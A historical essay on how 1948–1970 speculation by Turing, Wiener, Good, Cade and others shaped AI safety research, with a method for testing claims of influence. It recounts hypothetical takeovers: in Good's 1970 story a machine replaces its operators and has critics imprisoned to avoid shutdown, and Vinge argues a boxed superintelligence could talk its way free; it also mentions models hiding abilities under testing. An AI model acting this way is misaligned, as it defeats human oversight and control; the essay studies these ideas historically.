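# How early claims about machine superintelligence shaped AI safety research

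## AI safety research and what it means for an old claim to shape it

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The field took shape after 2000, when a few small institutes and online communities began to study the risks of machines more capable than people. University groups, AI companies and government institutes in many countries now work on it. Its best-known worry is much older. Between 1948 and 1970, the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the statistician I. J. Good and several others wrote that machines would one day surpass humans and might escape their control. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, credit such speculation with a "profound influence" on later thinkers. Whether they are right, and whether the influence helped the field, depends on what the field is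 for and what counts as influence.

### What the field works on

Much of the work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system act on the goals or values that its developers or users intend. Alignment is only part of safety, because even a perfectly aligned system can do harm if its user wants it to. Researchers worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a system able to do the range of intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence, which is an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field.

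A research agenda is a published list of problems that a group considers worth working on, with its reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a current example, written after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It includes sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are harmful, on the grounds that language models have played a part in suicides and other incidents among vulnerable people, sometimes by supporting the harmful plan. It calls for research to prevent and measure the behaviour, and for trials of the effects on mental health in which developers release a system gradually, as doctors do with a new drug. The agenda is intended to guide research funding, so a problem missing from it may also go unfunded.

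The same agenda calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities. That problem falls under loss of control and has an obvious precursor in the warnings of Turing's generation, whereas sycophancy has no precursor as obvious.

### Any harm, or only catastrophe

Whether both problems belong to AI safety depends on which of two definitions one holds, as *What Is AI Safety?* by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) shows. On what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms include bias, loss of privacy and misinformation as well as human extinction. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future systems.

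Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that many researchers would say they accept the broad definition if asked, but work by the narrow one. The stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, is the danger that powerful misaligned AIs may pose to civilisation. The history of the term does not settle which definition is right. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, says in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that he coined "AI Safety" in 2010 as shorthand for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering". Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that the phrase has referred to catastrophic risk from the start. Usage is still mixed. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, a forum essay, describes the term as shorthand for safety from existential risk that also covers a wider set of concerns.

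Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition for two reasons. First, it keeps together problems that share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained, and a definition limited to catastrophic risks would cover only part of that problem. Second, they expect the broad definition to reduce more harm, because the boundaries of a field affect who reads whom, which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult. Under the narrow definition, an experiment on a present-day model counts as safety work only if the researchers add that its lesson will carry over to future systems, and those who add this are mostly people already worried about catastrophe.

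Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the objection that a broader field would neglect the worst dangers. They reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and would keep its place wherever it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it would not. This part of their case is weaker than the argument from shared causes because it compares a community that is assumed to rank projects by the harm each can be expected to prevent with communities that do the same under a restriction. The unrestricted community therefore does better almost by definition. Real funders rank projects badly, and a group formed around one neglected danger may do more about it than a broad field that follows whatever harm is in the news.

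They also reject a definition that would limit the field to the methods of safety engineering. That definition would exclude conceptual arguments about whether intelligent machines would have reasons to act against people, and therefore most of what Turing's generation said on the subject.

Whether old ideas narrowed the field depends in large part on the choice between the broad and narrow definitions. Suppose that researchers inspired by Good had spent twenty years on the control of a single superintelligent machine and had ignored biased hiring software. They would have neglected part of their subject under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. To show that their work was too narrow under the narrow definition, a critic would have to name a catastrophe they had overlooked, such as a pandemic engineered with the help of AI.

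### Framing assumptions

An old idea can narrow a field by becoming a framing assumption, which is a belief about what advanced AI will be like that determines which problems look important. People often hold such beliefs without arguing for them. For example, someone who expects one machine to overtake the world in a week will want its goals to be right before anyone switches it on, while someone who expects thousands of systems to improve over decades will care more about monitoring, law and competition between companies. Their research agendas may have little in common even if they agree on every fact about present-day AI.

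Burden et al. compress the case for existential risk, as its proponents made it up to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), into a short argument. Progress will be discontinuous, meaning that it will come in sudden, large jumps. It will lead to a generally capable, goal-directed superintelligence able to dominate the rest of the world, and almost any goal such a machine might have would end in catastrophe unless its designers were very careful. Five framing assumptions stand behind arguments of this type:

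- Intelligence is a single scale, on which machines will draw level with humans and then pass them.
- An advanced machine pursues a fixed goal, whatever its makers later come to want.
- Machines able to design better machines will set off an explosive process of self-improvement.
- A single machine will come to dominate all the others, and humanity with them.
- The takeover will be sudden and leave people little time to respond.

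All five have some precedent in texts written before 1970. A precedent is not yet an influence.

### Four tests of influence

The statement that Good "influenced" AI safety can mean anything from a quotation in an introduction to the reason the field exists. An early claim shaped later research in the full sense if it passes four tests:

1. Citation: the later author cites the early one.
2. Transmission: a chain of people or texts carried the claim to the later author before the later work took shape.
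3. Premise: the later argument needs the early claim, so that its conclusion no longer follows once the claim is gone.
4. Difference: without the early claim the later research would have been different, in its problems, its methods or its timing.

The difference test matters most and is the hardest to apply, since nobody can rerun the history of the field without Good's paper. The other tests mainly supply evidence for it, some stronger than others. A claim must be transmitted to make a difference, but it need not be cited, because people also pass on ideas in conversation. The premise test can establish a logical connection but not a historical one, since an argument may depend on a proposition that Good once stated even if its author never heard of him.

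Suppose an essayist predicts in 1955 that talking machines will flatter their owners. In 2024, engineers at a chatbot company notice in their records that their model agrees with users who are plainly wrong, and they build a test to measure how often this happens. While drafting the paper, one of them searches for old remarks about flattery, finds the essay and quotes it in the opening sentence. The essay passes the citation test but fails the others, because the team found it after the work was done, the argument rests on the company's records, and without the essay the paper would have lost only one sentence. If the head of the team had instead read the essay as a student and gone looking for flattery before any record showed it, when nobody else was looking, the essay would pass the difference test, even if the finished paper were identical.

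*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey in which 9,380 researchers graded 17,154 references in their own papers by how much each had influenced their choices. They graded the influence of 54 percent of the references as "minor" or "very minor", and the lowest grade meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference. The estimated probability that a reference had a major influence rises from 6.2 percent for a work with a single citation to 20.6 percent for one with 10,000. A reference to a celebrated early text is therefore weak evidence that the text influenced the research, though better evidence than a reference to an obscure one.

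These grades are the authors' own account of themselves, and the historian Quentin Skinner taught colleagues to distrust such evidence. In *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, Skinner (1966) pointed out that a writer's acknowledgement of a predecessor shows only that the writer claims the debt. The writer may have picked up the predecessor's views at second hand, or may name a great authority to hide a less impressive source. Resemblance between two texts doesn't prove influence either, because it may be chance, or a third text may contain the same idea. A historian who falls back on finding "echoes" reports only that one text calls another to mind. Skinner concluded that a claim of influence is never better than a bet or a guess, and advised historians to describe the whole setting in which a text arose.

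Skinner's warning is too severe for a field this young. His recurring example was Thomas Hobbes's supposed influence on John Locke, a fellow philosopher of the seventeenth century. The people who founded AI safety left dated drafts, emails and forum posts, and many of them can still answer questions, so guesses about what they read can at least be well informed. The warning does fully apply to the habit of inferring influence from resemblance, since two other processes can produce the same resemblance.

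### Rediscovery and the canon assembled afterwards

One of these is independent rediscovery, in which later thinkers reach the same idea by themselves. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had collected nearly 150 such cases by 1922. These cases led the sociologist Robert Merton to propose, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once need special explanation. Merton (1963) noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered this theory too.

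Larger datasets partly support Merton. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older reference, which they treated as a sign that the papers did the same job. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, as Merton held, but that the numbers follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few breakthroughs recur far more often than the rest. Merton's model had assumed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of events that occur at random at a steady average rate. Because rediscovery is so uneven, its overall rate is a poor guide to any particular idea.

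Some early claims about machines look easy to rediscover. Anyone who believes that a machine could do all of a person's intellectual work, and who notices that designing machines is intellectual work, is one step away from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. But Merton's cases of independent discovery are mostly findings about nature, which two strangers can each reach by experiment. No experimental result required anyone in the 1990s to picture the future as Good had, so a detailed match between two speculations is better evidence that one influenced the other than a match between two measurements would be.

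In the other process, researchers who already have their ideas look for earlier people who said similar things and assemble them into a canon. Muehlhauser (2012) compiled such a canon in *AI Risk & Opportunity* while running the Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations devoted to AI risk. The timeline runs from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1993. When a reader asked what use it was, Muehlhauser answered that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that was new to him, but that he had not found one.

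The answer fits equally well whether the earlier writers influenced later work or contributed nothing to it. Burden et al. note that Vinge's 1993 essay drew heavily on Good, and an idea passed down through Vinge would also have been familiar by 2012.

This line of thinkers has since become a standard account. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a reference article on the Alignment Forum by pedrochaves et al., summarises Muehlhauser's series. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a paragraph of history from Butler and the playwright Karel Čapek to Turing, Wiener and Good. All five pass the citation test there, but the paragraph doesn't show whether the classification would have been different without them. Skinner described histories of this kind as linking "a conventional canon" of eminent texts and treating it as the thought of an age.

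Inheritance requires that a founder encountered the claim, directly or through others, before starting the work. Rediscovery is more plausible if people without such contact made the same argument, and the canon explanation is more plausible if the citations began only after the research was well under way. More than one explanation can be true, since one founder may have read Good while another worked out the same argument alone. Little evidence is available from the 1990s, when several people who later became founders debated these ideas on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. According to Muehlhauser, its subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private.

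## What Turing, Good, Wiener and others claimed, 1948 to 1970

Later authors tend to quote a sentence or two from each early writer, and the surrounding sentences often change the meaning. The early writers disagreed about how many machines there would be, how fast events would move, and whether machines more intelligent than people would bring disaster or rescue.

### Von Neumann on machines that build machines

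The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, asked in lectures in 1948 and 1949 whether a machine could build another machine more complicated than itself. Ordinary experience suggests not, since a lathe makes parts simpler than itself, but living things reproduce, and some have had descendants more complex than themselves.

In a 1948 lecture excerpted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, von Neumann said that automata (self-operating machines) below a minimum level of complexity can build only simpler ones, while those above it can copy themselves "or even construct higher entities". At the University of Illinois in December 1949, he added that above this level the process of automata building other automata, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself.

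These claims concern what is possible in principle. "Explosive" describes the growth of complexity from one generation of machines to the next, and von Neumann gave no rate for it. He did not mention human intelligence or any danger to people in these passages. Muehlhauser judges that he came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. That is fair with regard to the chain of ever better machines, but an intelligence explosion also requires that the machines become more intelligent and overtake people on the same scale.

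### Turing's two radio talks

Turing compared machines with people in two BBC radio talks in 1951. The BBC broadcast the first, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), on 15 May, in a series of lectures by British computer pioneers, and repeated it in July. According to his mother, Turing did not listen to the original broadcast but found the courage to listen to the repeat.

*Can Digital Computers Think?* mostly argues that a computer could deserve to be called a brain. A digital computer is universal, so with the right program it can work out what any other calculating machine would do. If a brain is a calculating machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like one. Turing named the assumptions a critic could dispute. The brain's behaviour must be predictable by calculation, which the astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum-mechanical grounds. The computer must also have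 enough storage, probably at least a hundred times that of the computer at Manchester. Turing admitted that nobody knew how to write the program, though he thought a machine would probably, by the end of the century, answer typed questions so well that people would struggle to tell it from a man.

Turing raised the danger only near the end, among what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines. He said that many people oppose such machines simply because they dislike the idea, and that one unpleasant possibility is that a machine might think more intelligently than we do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Pigs or rats might in theory supersede us too, but people have lived with them for so long that they no longer worry about it. Turing thought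 "this new danger is much closer". If it came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote". He refused to offer the customary comfort that some human characteristic would always be beyond a machine.

Turing gave the second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme. This time he assumed "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. He predicted that intellectuals would fear for their jobs but would be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He concluded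 that at some stage people would have to expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reprints the passage.

Butler had argued in an 1863 essay, *Darwin among the Machines*, that people were creating their own successors and would in time find themselves "the inferior race", and he called for every machine to be destroyed. He returned to the theme in *Erewhon* (1872), the satirical novel that Turing cited.

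Turing writes of machines in the plural throughout. They improve by talking to each other, much as scholars do, and none of them redesigns itself or defeats the rest. He expects the machines to overtake people soon after machine thinking begins and to take control "at some stage" after that, which could mean a year or a century. Muehlhauser lists the passage as an early statement of a "potentially rapid transition" from machine intelligence to machine takeover, but replaces Turing's mention of immortality and conversation with an ellipsis. The cut puts the quick overtaking right next to the takeover and removes the only reasons Turing gave for expecting the first to lead to the second.

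Turing did not ask in either passage what goal the machines would have. He believed that programming a machine to think should be like teaching, and he compared giving a computer its orders to planting a seed, which sprouts whether or not the gardener understands how.

### Was Turing mocking the fear?

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks that later alarmists have missed Turing's humour (*Mocking AI Panic*, 2015). British newspapers of the 1940s had greeted the first computers with talk of "the monster in control" and of humans as "degenerate serfs", and she reads Turing's response as gentle mockery. In her view, his remark about the pig and the rat and his suggestion about turning off the power were dry humour, and Butler, whom he mentioned with approval, was ridiculing the opponents of machinery. She grants that the humour had "a serious edge", because Turing seemed almost to welcome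 the lesson in humility.

*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, makes the stronger claim that Turing was satirising both optimists and pessimists. In its account, he made fun of the optimists by telling a newspaper that another machine would be the best judge of a sonnet written by a machine, and he cited *Erewhon* to signal that his gloomier remarks were ironic.

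The wording of the talks counts against much of this. Turing mentioned the pig and the rat in the May broadcast, where he never mentioned Butler. He referred to *Erewhon* in the Manchester talk, so the May audience could not have used that reference to interpret the pig. He brought in the pig for contrast, not as a punchline. It was a possibility that nobody worries about because it is millions of years away, whereas the machine, he told his listeners, was much closer and "can give us anxiety". The Oxford University Press article quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but omits the qualification that follows in the same sentence. Proudfoot quotes the whole phrase but attaches to it the prediction that machines would take control, which comes from the Manchester talk.

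Nine years later, Wiener cited Butler as having foreseen a catastrophe, so citing Butler was not a reliable sign of irony either.

Proudfoot is right that Turing was amused. The best evidence is that he put the danger under the irrational arguments, as a reason why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. Gonçalves accounts for both the amusement and the anxiety by reading Turing's irony as satire of intellectuals who could not bear the thought of a rival. One of them was the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had attacked the idea of thinking machines in a 1949 lecture as a threat to religious belief and human happiness. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, so it was probably not a passing quip, and concludes that Turing believed the machines were a real possibility. The further suggestion that Turing hoped they would spread power more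 evenly through society is a reconstruction, and the two radio passages alone don't establish it.

This evidence suggests that Turing was mocking human vanity but also meant his forecast seriously. He described humanity's loss of position mainly as a humiliation and did not call on anyone to prevent it. He is a much stronger precedent for the belief that machines will surpass people than for the belief that researchers should do something about it.

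### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener did want something done. He was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured to a committee on science and human welfare at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He adapted the lecture for the journal *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

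Wiener began by attacking the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program. It scored possible moves by weighting features such as the number of pieces lost, and it adjusted the weights by studying earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but he worried that they would understand it too late, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. A switch within reach does not solve this, because the operator must also know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because the brain gets no feedback about their position.

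Wiener concluded that when we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we truly want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles may win on points but destroy the country, if the rules for winning do not match what the country wants. Similarly, in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for 200 pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

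None of this requires a machine more intelligent than a person. Wiener said explicitly that machines may outperform people at a task without surpassing human intelligence in any way, and an ordinary automated factory is enough to ruin the bottle-maker. He had many separate machines in mind, each with its own owner and job. In his account, machines operate quickly, but the general "dominance of the machine" that Butler had foreseen only "comes nearer and nearer" as they grow more capable. He also expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of thinking for a long time, though that level might keep rising. He would not endorse his friends' forecast of master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, in a period when the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made much bolder predictions.

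Wiener did look further ahead in one of the article's arguments. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was the clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in a letter to *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that people have not put in. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or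 that the human will is an illusion.

This objection has some force against the comparison with slaves, which does suggest a creature with wishes of its own, but it doesn't answer the bottle factory example. The genies in Wiener's stories are dangerous because they grant wishes literally, and the factory's unsold bottles follow from the owner's instructions, as Samuel said they must. In 1951, Turing had already answered an earlier version of the objection, by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. He agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, but said that we need not know what we are doing when we give the order.

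The press followed the dispute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces headlines from both sides, including "Machines That Think Held Evil" and an assurance from IBM's experts that electronic brains posed no threat. It also recounts that earlier, in 1949, an editor of *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an essay on the machine age, turned down two drafts and then proposed combining them, which Wiener declined to do. The surviving draft already contains the genie, the monkey's paw and the prediction that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. Vice quotes its remark that every degree of independence we give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

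That draft complicates Samuel's later account of Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on one of Wiener's essays from the early 1950s. He described the Wiener of 1952 as complacent and held that Wiener developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation only later. Yet in the essay Samuel found level-headed, Wiener located the danger in "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is also the moral of the bottle factory. Wiener's tone changed, but he had formed the core of the argument by 1949. Samuel thought in 1981 that events had shown the fears to be "largely unjustified".

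### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good came to the subject through Turing, whom he served as chief statistician for much of the war at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre. According to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from James Barrat's book on AI, the two men discussed intelligent machines there. They therefore did not reach their later shared views independently.

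Good first described an explosion in a lecture for IBM's research staff, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Perceptrons were early artificial neural networks, which learned to recognise simple patterns. Once people had designed a good enough machine, Good told them, it could design a better one, and at that point an "explosion" would "clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The outcome might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings". (Barrat dates the birth of the idea to the years after IBM asked Good to assess the perceptron in 1960, which the 1959 lecture shows to be too late.)

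The famous version of the intelligence explosion argument came later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published in the technical series *Advances in Computers*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He devoted much of the paper to a theory of how the brain works, because he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

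Good was less certain about other steps. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had argued that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because people could make human brains more cheaply by having children. Good replied that this overlooked the intelligence explosion. If such a machine were possible, he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He said he was in no position to guess the principles of the later machines that ultraintelligent machines would design.

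Barrat points out that people who quote Good's paper almost always leave out its opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good was recommending that the machine be built. He thought it might solve social problems caused by "microbes and men" as well as those it would cause itself, and he expected people to fear, respect and "perhaps even" love such machines. In a 1962 chapter, he had already imagined them giving political and economic advice to make up for the unemployment and overpopulation that their success would cause.

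The second omission comes at the end of Good's best-known sentence, which calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A web page of Good's quotations keeps the opening sentence of the paper but puts a full stop after "make" in this one, so that it reads as an unconditional promise. The full sentence makes the promise depend on a problem that Good had not solved and expected the machine itself to solve. He was still considering that approach in 1982, when he suggested that one might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to settle the philosophical questions on which an ethical machine depends.

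Without its opening sentence, Good's paper reads mainly as a prediction of disaster. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi presents Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine as the origin of an "old fear". Good does express fear in the paper, but his first concern was that humanity might build the machine too late.

Good wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine" in the singular, which may have encouraged later readers to picture a single ruler. He meant only that one machine would come first. In his account, the explosion that follows produces more machines, and he did not say that the first would suppress the others.

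### Cade and the race between nations

The British popular-science writer Maxwell Cade (1966) described how a machine could become a country's sole ruler, in a book that Muehlhauser quotes at length. He argued that building a machine of superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and that a country that had paid for one would want its advice on national policy. The government would then have to either restrict the machine's information and get poor advice, or give it full access and in effect hand it control of the country.

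Cade believed that a country under such a machine would rise quickly to world domination, so somebody was certain to build one. Other nations would have to choose between surrendering control to "mechanical ministers" of their own and submitting to countries that had already done so. The process would end in "a single supreme central authority" over the whole Earth.

In Cade's argument, the machines take over because governments compete and political leaders "slowly come to realize" what they can build. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, also from 1966, is about a similar arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, but in the novel one of the computers improves itself until it controls the planet.

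### Good's story of the operators

Good returned to the subject in *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers* (1970), a paper for a journal of environmental studies. In the main passages, which Muehlhauser gives, Good argued that people should start an association to consider the possibility of an early ultraintelligent machine, even if the chance of one was small, because the repercussions for good or ill would be enormous. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. This is the closest that any of these writers came to proposing a field of AI safety research.

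He also discussed Turing's passing suggestion that people could always turn off the power. In Good's story, the machine first recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who do not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

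In Good's story, the machine takes over gradually. It begins with advice that a sensible manager might accept, and it removes the people who could have switched it off long before it uses force. Muehlhauser's summary, that the machine outsmarts its overseers, omits these steps. Good did not explain why the machine would try to stay switched on.

He thought that if machines replaced people and could not be conscious, there would be "only a zombie world", which he valued at zero. He preferred this to societies in which most people live in misery while a few live in luxury, because he valued those below zero.

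### Did Good change his mind?

Barrat reports that Good reversed his opening sentence at the end of his career. Barrat's evidence is a short autobiography that Good wrote in the third person in 1998, at 82, for an IEEE Computer Society award. Nobody read it out at the ceremony. Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death, when Barrat came to Virginia to research his book.

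In the passage that Barrat prints, Good recalled writing the sentence about survival during the Cold War and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He wrote that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

The quotation explicitly shows that Good reversed his position, although the evidence is a single document that reached the public through one author, and Good wrote "suspects". Barrat, who had previously grouped Good with the optimists, calls it a U-turn. That grouping was too simple, because Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and executions in 1970, but his recommendation did change. In 1965 he wanted the machine built early and hoped it would be docile. In 1998 he expected rivalry between nations to produce it whether or not anyone could control it, which is close to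 what Cade had argued.

The note cannot have influenced the founders of AI safety research before Barrat's book appeared in 2013. In the work they could read before then, Good wanted the machine built.

### The texts against the five assumptions

None of these writers held all five of the framing assumptions behind the later case for existential risk. Good proposed the intelligence explosion, which von Neumann had partly anticipated. The concern with a badly chosen purpose comes mainly from Wiener, and the idea of a single ruler comes from Cade. The idea of a sudden takeover has the least support, since Turing did not specify a timescale and both Cade and Good, in 1970, described a gradual transfer of power. Crediting all five assumptions to "Turing, Wiener and Good" combines claims that these men made separately, and in places adds to them.

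| Author | Intelligence as one scale | Fixed goal | Explosive self-improvement | One dominant machine | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1948–49 | A scale of complexity, without people on it | Absent | Complexity grows by generations, at no stated rate | No, many automata | No takeover |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes, machines "outstrip" people | Absent; machines learn as pupils do | No, they improve by conversation | No, many machines | Quick overtaking, control "at some stage" |
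| Good, 1959 | Implied | People should give machines the aim of service | Yes | No, "machines" | Fast explosion; takeover not described |
| Wiener, 1960 | No, the brain stays ahead at some levels | Yes, people set it and may be unable to correct it in time | No, machines learn within a task | No, many separate machines | Fast single failures, gradual dominance |
| Samuel, 1960 | Not discussed | All intentions come from the programmer | Not discussed | Not discussed | Denies that machines have a will |
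| Good, 1965 | Yes, by definition | Absent; hopes for docility | Yes | One comes first, others follow | Fast explosion; takeover not described |
| Cade, 1966 | Assumed | Absent; machines direct national policy | No | Yes, at the end of a race between nations | No, gradual |
| Good, 1970 | Assumed | "Motivation" needs watching | Plays no part in the story of the operators | One machine in the story, later a "society of machines" | No, step by step |

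## How the claims reached the founders of AI safety, 1970 to 2016

### Thirty years without a field

In 1970 Good asked for an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine, but none seems to have formed before the end of the century. The first organisation in *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, is the Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000. The compilers could have missed a short-lived society, but they tried to cover the earlier speculation as fully as possible. For the 1970s and 1980s they found mostly fiction and passing remarks, and nobody turned the remarks into research. One such remark came from Julius Lukasiewicz, who in 1974 repeated Good's sentence about the survival of man, added that the machine might instead make the human race redundant, and doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict its impact.

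Failed forecasts are part of the explanation. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and his colleague Allen Newell had already predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. By 1985, no machine came close to what Simon had described.

The most extravagant forecast of the period appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". In Darrach's version, the machine would then educate itself, reach the level of a genius within months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him. Since it is his word against Darrach's, the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed,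 but it does show that a mass-circulation magazine printed a dated forecast of an intelligence explosion five years after Good's paper.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered on its promises, and British funding for the field shrank. A second slump followed in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) collapsed. Anyone applying for a grant in those years had good reason to avoid discussing machines more intelligent than people.

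The embarrassment lasted a long time. Burden et al. recount that the astronomer Martin Rees took catastrophic risks seriously enough to write a book about them, *Our Final Century*, but placed believers in a coming technological "singularity" at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared their belief to the Rapture. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) described watching all four White House symposia on AI and noticing how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues.

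Disrepute cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not explain the neglect of Wiener's problem. His bottle factory example did not depend on superintelligence, so a missed deadline for human-level AI did not refute it. His problem was more likely neglected because the machines of the time were too simple to show it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests a similar reason for the neglect of harmful side effects and dangerous ways of gaming an objective. These require complex surroundings and fairly sophisticated agents, which "may explain why these problems have received so little study in the past".

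One exception came in 1994, when the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni called for research on the safety of software agents. They argued that society would reject such agents unless researchers had a credible way to make them safe, and they worried about programs that might delete someone's files. The founders of AI safety started instead from Good's worry about superintelligence, and they mostly came from outside academic AI.

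### From Moravec and Vinge to the Singularity Institute

The roboticist Hans Moravec restated the danger in *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he granted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but argued that people had little choice except to build them, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would strike sooner or later, and only a large, competent and fast-growing culture could expect to survive. His argument is close to Good's opening sentence of 1965, though Good had not given this reason.

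Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, was more worried. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and described its consequences, including the physical extinction of humanity. Vinge also argued that confining a superintelligence would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The operators in Good's 1970 story lose control in a similar way, but because of office politics rather than a difference in speed.

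The Extropians mailing list began in 1991. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits it with hundreds of discussions whose ideas Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. The early posts are private. The timeline first gave 1998 as the start of the public record, but a reader who copied the archive found that it also held posts from 1996 and 1997.

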